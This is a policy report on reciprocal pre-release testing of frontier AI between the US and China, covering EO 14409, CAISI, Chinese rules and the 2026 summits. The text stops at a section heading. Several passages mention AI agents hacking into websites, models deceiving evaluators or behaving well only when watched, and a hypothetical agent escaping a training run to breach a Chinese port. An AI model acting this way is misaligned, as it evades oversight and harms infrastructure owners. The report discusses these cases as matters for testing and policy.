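# Would China Accept US Review of Its AI Models? Reciprocal Testing of Frontier AI Between Governments

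## What it means for one country to review another's AI models

In a pre-release review, a government or a tester it appoints examines an AI model before the public can use it. Governments care most about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lately they care most about what these models can do to computer systems. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Two months later President Trump signed an order for a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. China already had rules requiring some AI services to undergo a security assessment before opening to the public.

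The American order raised the question of what happens with other countries' models, especially Chinese ones, if OpenAI and Anthropic hand theirs to the government for testing. For now, nothing happens with the models of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers. A person familiar with the discussions says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the review depends on companies that want to be in the US government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that."

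The review also reportedly covers only closed models, which stay under their developer's control, while DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download theirs. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, explains the exemption for open models as a likely attempt to keep the United States competitive with China. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. The order's wording does not limit the review to American firms, so a Chinese developer with a closed model could in principle ask for one, though it is hard to see why it would.

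Washington's efforts on Chinese models aim instead to keep them out. One person quoted by Axios calls this "an access and procurement fight" and says negotiations over it are running separately. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an October 2026 bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese models with downloadable weights from government devices, a ban that would not depend on testing them.

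The United States would therefore need an agreement with China to review Chinese models before release, and Beijing would presumably want something in return. The natural request is reciprocity, where each side gives the other the same kind of access to its models that it receives. China would have to let American testers in, and the United States would have to tolerate Chinese testers at OpenAI. Negotiations over such a bargain would most likely start in the official dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026.

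### What a tester gets to see

How much reviewers can learn about a model depends on what the developer gives them. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them, so outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

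A tester with black-box access types in questions and reads the answers, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and inner workings. A third kind of access, between these two, is to a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make a public chatbot refuse dangerous requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models by agreement with developers, frequently receives such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They let a tester measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. A foreign government with the same access would have, during the test, a more dangerous tool than any paying customer gets.

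Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers have free white-box access and need nobody's permission. Before then, the weights are as secret as OpenAI's. An agreement to review Chinese models before release would therefore mainly affect the weeks before publication. Those weeks are important because a developer can switch off a hosted service if testers find a serious fault, but can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

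### Six levels of review

"Review" can mean anything from a meeting of experts to a veto. The scale below was created for this report and runs roughly from the least intrusive arrangement to the most. The examples are invented, but the institutions and companies in them are real.

1. Exchange methods. American and Chinese testers describe to each other how they check whether a model can break out of a sealed test computer.
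2. Exchange results. Washington tells Beijing that a forthcoming American model can find flaws in banking software, and Beijing passes on a similar finding about a Chinese one.
3. Run the same tests at home. Both governments agree on one set of hacking tasks. CAISI runs it on OpenAI's next model and a Chinese institute on DeepSeek's, and no foreigner touches either.
4. Accept each other's results. A Chinese company wants to sell a model in the United States, and American officials take the Chinese test report in place of a test of their own. Such an arrangement goes by the name of mutual recognition.
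5. Test each other's models. CAISI's staff get two weeks with an unreleased Moonshot model, and Chinese testers get two weeks with an unreleased one from Anthropic.
6. Have a say over release. Beijing can hold up an American model until the developer mends a fault that Chinese testers have found, and Washington can do the same to a Chinese model.

The order of levels four and five is debatable. Level four requires no access, but it requires a lot of trust, since each government has to take the other's word for a test it did not see. Two rivals might well find it easier to let each other's testers type questions into a model (a modest form of level five) than to rely on each other's certificates.

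Each country's domestic practice matters mainly for levels one and three, because it shows what tests each side could offer. It also matters for level six, because a government can hardly share a power to stop releases that it does not have.

### How the United States tests models before release

In the older of two American arrangements, individual companies sign agreements with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

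Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before public release and can continue testing them afterwards. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The testing produces information for the government and "voluntary product improvements" by the company. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, who decides what to do.

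By the spring the administration was considering a firmer policy. An early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. A later draft made review voluntary and gave the government a 90-day window for it. Just Security reports that Trump pulled that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the window to at most 30 days.

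The text of the order, Executive Order 14409, is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can attack computer systems, and fix the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
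2. A developer with a model in the making can ask the government whether it reaches that score. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

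The order's window covers up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press reports, including The Standard's, often describe it instead as 30 days before public release. Trusted partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could have it for more than 30 days before its public launch, although a developer may offer a shorter window.

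Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security describes the clause as a June addition, while Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that it was already in the May draft. Both report that neither version made the review compulsory.

For a foreign government, the scope and secrecy of the order's benchmark matter more than the length of the window. The benchmark covers only cyber attack, so a model that posed no cyber threat but could greatly help someone make biological weapons would not qualify. CAISI's agreements cover national security more widely. The benchmark is also classified, which is a problem even at level one of the scale, because Washington cannot exchange a test method that it keeps secret from most of its own citizens. De Mooy (2026), in *Five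 Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a way round this, though with American developers in mind. For decades, export-control rules have published plain thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. A published threshold for AI models could also provide common ground with Beijing.

Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. Her concern is domestic credibility, but the problem is larger abroad. A Chinese developer that volunteered a model would be submitting it to the judgement of an American intelligence service, and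 Beijing would have to take that service's word for any American result.

The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies on 4 August and said it had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework forbids developers to share their models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States has already ruled out level five for participating companies, and few people outside the process can know this.

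The word "voluntary" also needs some care, because the government has restricted access to models both by order and by pressure. In June it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order, which appears to be the same episode. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restricted phase lasted two weeks.

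Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That overstates the order's force a little, since it gives nobody the power to block a release, but it seems about right as a description of the choice developers face. The government has shown that it can delay a model by other means, and a company that declines a review has reason to wonder whether the government will use them. Those means work on American companies but would have very little effect on a laboratory in Hangzhou.

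Changes in the autumn mostly moved the checking back towards the companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, an independent external auditor and a review by the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these promises. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

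CAISI has grown weaker. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most documents from 2026 use CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials say its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If Washington wanted a civilian agency to deal with Chinese testers, CAISI would be the obvious candidate, but it is currently short of resources.

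Congress is considering a stricter version, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber attack. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports. The bill has gone to committee. Until something like it passes, the United States has no standing legal power over the release of a model as such, so it has no such power to share with Beijing at level six.

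### How China tests models before release

Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded Hello China Tech, explains in an interview with The Indian Express that Chinese rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They largely exclude models that are kept in the laboratory or used only by foreigners. The main binding text is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. As issued in 2023, it requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots.

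In outline, a company with such a service has duties from the training stage on, covering how it handles training data and organises annotation, the labelling of data by people. Before launch it carries out the security assessment and files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. Regulators may inspect the training data, the annotation and the algorithms, so they can examine how the underlying model was made even though the duty falls on the service. After launch the company must control content, protect users and label AI-generated content.

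This lets Chinese regulators attach conditions to public access before a model launches, a power the American order does not give US officials. It is less clear how thoroughly Chinese regulators check for the dangers that worry Washington. Nothing in Zhao's account suggests that the binding rules include a counterpart to the NSA's cyber benchmark, but the account is an analyst's summary and does not cover what the CAC does in individual cases.

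Those dangers do appear in a newer document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body. It names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to validate safety during training. The framework is only guidance and, as Zhao points out, gives no evaluator a right that a court or regulator could enforce. TC260 also published a practice guide in July on the safe use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and opened a consultation in September on a guide to developing them securely. Neither guide is a mandatory standard.

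The American accord of September and the Chinese framework both cover models that gain unauthorized access to computer systems. The two countries' documents are therefore most similar on loss of control, but neither the accord nor the framework is legally binding. That may even make it easier to exchange methods, since the two governments could discuss how a model escapes from a test environment without changing a law or sharing classified files.

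| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Federal agencies under the order, with the NSA deciding which models qualify; CAISI under its own agreements | The service provider owes an assessment and a filing; regulators can inspect |
| When | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners; CAISI also tests after release | Before a public service launches, with further duties afterwards |
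| For what risks | Cyber attack under the order; national security more widely at CAISI | Training data, annotation, algorithms and content; loss of control only as guidance |
| Power to stop a release | None under the order, though the government has delayed models by other means | Regulators can attach conditions to public access to a service |
| Open-weight models | Reportedly exempt | Publishing weights may not count as offering a service |

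Neither system clearly covers open-weight models. In Zhao's reading, simply publishing weights may not clearly count as a service to the public in China. The American framework reportedly doesn't cover such models. The Chinese models that Americans ask about are open-weight, so neither country is certain to test them before release. The gap is smaller in China because a developer that also runs a chatbot there on the same model comes under the rules. But the filing concerns the chatbot, and the company could in principle publish the weights first.

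This affects what Beijing could offer. If the two sides agreed to share the results of their existing reviews, Washington would get files on Chinese chatbots that contain a lot about training data and content but possibly little about whether the model can hack into a power station. Beijing would get results from a secret benchmark for a few closed American models. Both might feel they had received too little, which is a reason to choose level three, where they would agree on the tests first.

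### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more intrusive kind of review in September 2026. An independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory, with about the same access as an employee, and follow a model's training continuously. Checkpoints would apply when the model showed dangerous capabilities that the parties had specified in advance. No American rule requires such a review.

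An evaluator embedded in the laboratory would differ from both governments' procedures in who examines the model and when. The American order gives officials up to a month with a model that is nearly ready for its first outside users. Chinese regulators can look back at the training data and algorithms, but their rules give no outside evaluator a continuing place in the laboratory, as Zhao notes. An embedded evaluator could notice a dangerous ability as it emerged, months before there was a release to delay. This would be valuable for open-weight models, because there is little anyone can do after publication.

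The weakness of embedded evaluation is that it depends on the laboratory's consent. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access and disregard their findings. An embedded evaluator whom the company can remove has less power over it than a regulator who can withhold permission to launch, even if the evaluator sees much more.

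Between rivals, the proposal would be the deepest form of level five, and it is hard to imagine either side agreeing to it soon. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access at Anthropic would work close to the model weights and training methods. In his essay, Amodei calls for measures to keep both from China. He pairs the slower pace with a block on chip sales, curbs on unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities) and protection against the theft of weights. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a plan by its competitive consequences as well as its safety benefits.

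## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other test its models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The meetings produced an official dialogue on AI, a channel for warning each other about incidents, and an understanding, so far only spoken, about AI in military decisions. The closest thing to a commitment on review is one sentence from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release.

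Statements like these are decent evidence of what each government is willing to say publicly. Beijing announced a dialogue before Washington did, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought discussing AI safety with Americans was humiliating. The statements are much weaker evidence of how either side would behave under an agreement, because an official can welcome "exchanges" without handing anything over. Omissions are even harder to interpret, since a government may leave a subject out because it refuses to discuss it or is saving it for the negotiation.

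### Beijing in May

After the first summit, the two governments gave different accounts of whether AI had been part of it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing meeting lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI as one of the summit's outcomes but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that the talks were to deal with AI governance and that both countries feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

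Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two sides' summaries of the whole summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity," with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. The pattern was reversed on AI, where the only concrete item came from Beijing.

Washington's silence may have been related to a dispute over theft. Before the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The administration might not have wanted to publicize a friendly talk about AI so soon after making that accusation. This is a guess, and Washington may also have been undecided.

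The dialogue had no date or agenda, and nobody had said it would cover testing, so it did not reach even level one of the scale, the exchange of test methods. Chinese scholars were still hopeful. In its analysis of the summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credited the meeting with moving the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

### The September talks in New York

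Beijing said little in advance about the next step. On 7 September an AFP reporter asked whether the two countries would hold AI talks within weeks. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied only that the two sides were in touch about AI, according to 凤凰网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that He Yadong, the commerce ministry's spokesman, called them the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism at a briefing four days later. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two teams, according to the state broadcaster's account of the same briefing, 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The spokesman gave no details of the AI discussion. Bessent told CNBC that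 the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss risks and ways of communicating, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

Trade officials are a slightly odd choice to lead this, since neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs a body that tests models. In the United States, the NSA and CAISI are responsible for that work, and in China the CAC receives the security assessments. Bessent and He could agree that testers should meet, but they would have to leave the meetings to others. China's diplomats also seem not to be closely involved. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first convene, Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

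The other consequence is that AI is discussed in the same talks as tariffs and chips. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that China wants Washington to loosen its export restrictions on advanced chips. If Washington asked for access to unreleased Chinese models, looser chip restrictions would be an obvious thing for Beijing to request in return. A dispute over farm goods could also delay talks about hacking tests. The trade truce, after a two-month extension, runs only until 10 January 2027.

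### The Washington summit

The September summit produced the only AI agreement that both governments have put in writing, and their versions are almost the same. The American version is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit, whose points Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reproduce. The Chinese version is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

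| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
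| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing |
| Testing before release | Nothing | Nothing |

An exchange of views on risks could easily include how each side tests for them, so the dialogue could cover level one, although neither text commits either government to that.

The disagreement over the name is small but useful for judging later claims, because the White House presented as an agreement something closer to Chinese politeness. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, and the White House listed it among the things the leaders had agreed on. The Chinese foreign ministry then said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence".

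The leaders also described their aims differently. On the day the talks opened, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. The Korea Times reports that Xi spoke that day of keeping AI "always under human control". Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). These statements don't directly contradict Trump, since Beijing could want more talk about risk without wanting new rules that slow its own companies. But Beijing has not publicly endorsed his account of its position.

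CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical of the commitments, but its details are still missing. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*,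 Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asks whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash would count as an incident.

The two governments do need something like a hotline. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

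Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a training run and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American addresses. An American official calls and explains that the agent was acting on its own. The call is weak evidence, because an American official would say the same thing if the NSA had done it.

Testing could help here. If Washington had told Beijing months earlier that this model tended to leave its test environment, the explanation would be easier to believe. That earlier message would be level two, an exchange of results. The channel as announced covers only incidents that have already happened, perhaps with models that have been on sale for a year, and requires nobody to share what they found before release.

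Incident reporting may also produce less information from the Chinese side than from the American. OpenAI can monitor its own agents on its own servers, but DeepSeek can't monitor how people use weights they have downloaded to computers in other countries. Beijing might therefore have no incident to report until someone else had noticed it.

### Bessent's sentence about testing

Bessent put testing before release on the public record on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US, China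 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, includes the same sentence about testing.

This is level one. "Best practices" are methods, such as how to build a realistic test of whether a model can break into a network, or how to tell when a model is behaving well only because it is being watched. The sentence does not mention results, models or access. "Expect" is also a cautious verb, since it expresses an American hope and does not mean that Beijing has agreed. Because the American cyber benchmark is classified, the American methods would most likely have to come from CAISI.

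The Chinese statements on these meetings do not mention testing before release. It is absent from Xinhua's list of outcomes, the commerce ministry's account of the New York talks, and Xinhua's quotations from Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese officials had chances to raise it in the days after Bessent's speech. On 13 November Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should talk and cooperate more on technology and AI, and he opposed what he saw as a tendency to over-politicize these subjects and treat them too much as security matters, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state radio, VOV. On 16 November, when a reporter asked about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or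 form closed, exclusive circles around it, as reported by 曾 (2026) in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

Beijing's silence on testing is only weak evidence of a refusal. The White House also left testing out of its September text, so for most of the year neither side mentioned it. Earlier one-sided announcements had mixed outcomes. Only Beijing spoke of a dialogue in May, but Washington had confirmed it by September. That month, only Washington reported an agreement on what to call the technology, and Beijing never adopted the term. Beijing could likewise confirm Bessent's sentence or never take it up. A Chinese official could at least accept the subject without changing any position Beijing has stated in public.

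### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Relations had worsened slightly since their previous meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Washington had just put new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy.

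Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The American accounts contain more, but they came out bit by bit and only in spoken remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day, at the White House, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

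These phrases are too general to assign a level, because the guardrails could be anything from a promise to keep AI away from nuclear weapons to a shared set of tests.

Bessent made the most specific claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the same account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff (2026) compares Bessent's version with Xinhua's, which is noticeably broader, referring to human control of AI in general and not mentioning military action. After September's episode over the name,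 some caution seems right about an agreement that only one side has described.

The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and keeping it would not require either government to let outsiders test its models. But it shows, on a smaller scale, the problems a testing agreement would face. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have also yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a conflict.

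In the same interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models, that these models are dangerous, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. This position fits badly with inviting Chinese testers in. His claim about the source of attacks is wrong for 2026, given what OpenAI has admitted about its own agents. But Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and he did not mention testing Chinese models before release.

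### The exchange due in November

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says the meeting was planned for the 27th and that the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants online and in person. This is a single report with no official text behind it, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November, but an hour-long conversation that also had to cover trade, Iran and oil shipments is a poor substitute for a meeting of officials with testing on the agenda. The two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

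If the officials did meet, the word "testing" or "evaluation" in a Chinese account would mean that both sides had acknowledged what Bessent expected. Trade officials alone could do little more than agree to talk again, but the presence of anyone from CAISI or a Chinese testing institute would suggest that the two sides were discussing testing methods.

### How willing China seems to be

In these statements, neither government asks for access to the other's unreleased models, offers access to its own, or refuses it. Officials may have raised the subject in private. Readers can still judge from the public record which kinds of request would conflict with positions the two governments have already taken.

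A one-way American review of Chinese models would clash badly with Beijing's definition of reciprocity. Both governments say they want a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi has said reciprocity means that the two countries are equal in sovereignty, that neither stands above the other, and that each side's concerns get equal treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article from China Watch, a Chinese-sponsored supplement. Respect, in his account, includes respecting the other side's "core interests and major concerns". Under that definition of reciprocity, China could not let American officials examine DeepSeek's next model while Chinese officials had no access to OpenAI's. Reciprocal testing would fit the definition, at least on paper, but so would an arrangement in which neither government examined the other's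 models.

Beijing argues for talks on the grounds that AI is a common concern and that both large powers have a duty to manage it. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" on 28 September and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump, by contrast, told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. This disagreement matters less for reciprocal testing than it might seem, because a testing arrangement between two countries needs no global body, and Trump was promising joint work with Xi within days of that speech.

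His words seem to rule out level six, because a Chinese power to delay an American release would clearly be foreign control over the technology. They leave open whether Chinese testers could question an unreleased American model for two weeks, though it is hard to imagine Trump offering that.

Most analysts quoted around the time of the Shenzhen meeting expected modest steps. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks talks are possible partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead and so feels he can hold them without much risk. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could end the American willingness to talk. Beijing would also have a motive for caution, because the side that is behind has to show its rival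 exactly how far behind it is, even though it has more to learn from mutual testing.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, argued in Shenzhen that the two sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, partly to build trust. He meant farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips, so by his reasoning AI might have to wait. Some subjects within AI are easier than others, though. Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reports. Neither country would gain if a terrorist obtained a pathogen. American and Chinese testers could describe how they check whether a chatbot will help make one, and they would not have to reveal what their own governments' hackers can do.

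## What the law on each side lets a foreign reviewer see

Under the rules published so far, a Chinese developer could probably let American officials question an unreleased model over the internet without an export licence. Sending them a copy of one of the most advanced models already requires registering with China's commerce ministry, and would require a licence under rules proposed in October 2026. The United States has no standing rule requiring a licence for model weights as such, but the government has already cut foreigners off from American models once this year. Officials in both capitals could approve most of what a foreign tester would need, so the law only partly explains the absence of such tests.

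### China's data and secrecy laws

The most relevant rule is Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the relevant Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include model weights and test logs. CAISI is neither a court nor an enforcement agency, so on a plain reading Article 36 doesn't apply to it. But a cautious company would still ask the authorities first, because the Chinese term for law enforcement also covers the work of administrative regulators, and CAISI belongs to the same department as the officials who enforce American export controls.

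Under China's Counter-Espionage Law, the legal risk depends heavily on which American agency does the testing. Since 2023 the law's definition of espionage has included illegally supplying foreign organisations with data that bears on national security, even if the data is unclassified. The NSA has a role under the American order, and its staff might also join a test at CAISI. A Chinese engineer who uploaded an unreleased model for the NSA would take a personal risk that no confidentiality clause could remove.

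The state-secrets law is narrower because it protects classified information. It would not cover most commercial chatbots, but it might cover test results. If a Chinese government institute found that a model could break into the country's power grid, officials would have an obvious reason to classify the finding, and passing it to Washington would then need government permission. That matters for level two of the scale, the exchange of results, because the most useful findings are also the most likely to be secret.

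Separate rules govern sending training data abroad. The CAC must carry out a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) summarises the regulator's definition as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Exporting personal data can also require an assessment, a standard contract or a certification, depending mostly on the volume. These rules mainly affect a foreign tester who wants to read the training data, rather than one who asks only for the model's answers.

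Chinese officials have also objected to a foreign investigation they did not agree to. On 19 August 2026 the justice ministry found that the European Union's cross-border methods in investigating the online retailer JD.com amounted to improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to the weekly bulletin of 深圳市商务发展促进中心 (2026), a trade office in Shenzhen. The European investigation was compulsory, so the case is weak evidence about a test that a company volunteers for. But it suggests that Chinese officials would object more to an American demand sent straight to DeepSeek than to a request made through Beijing.

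### The October draft on exporting AI technology

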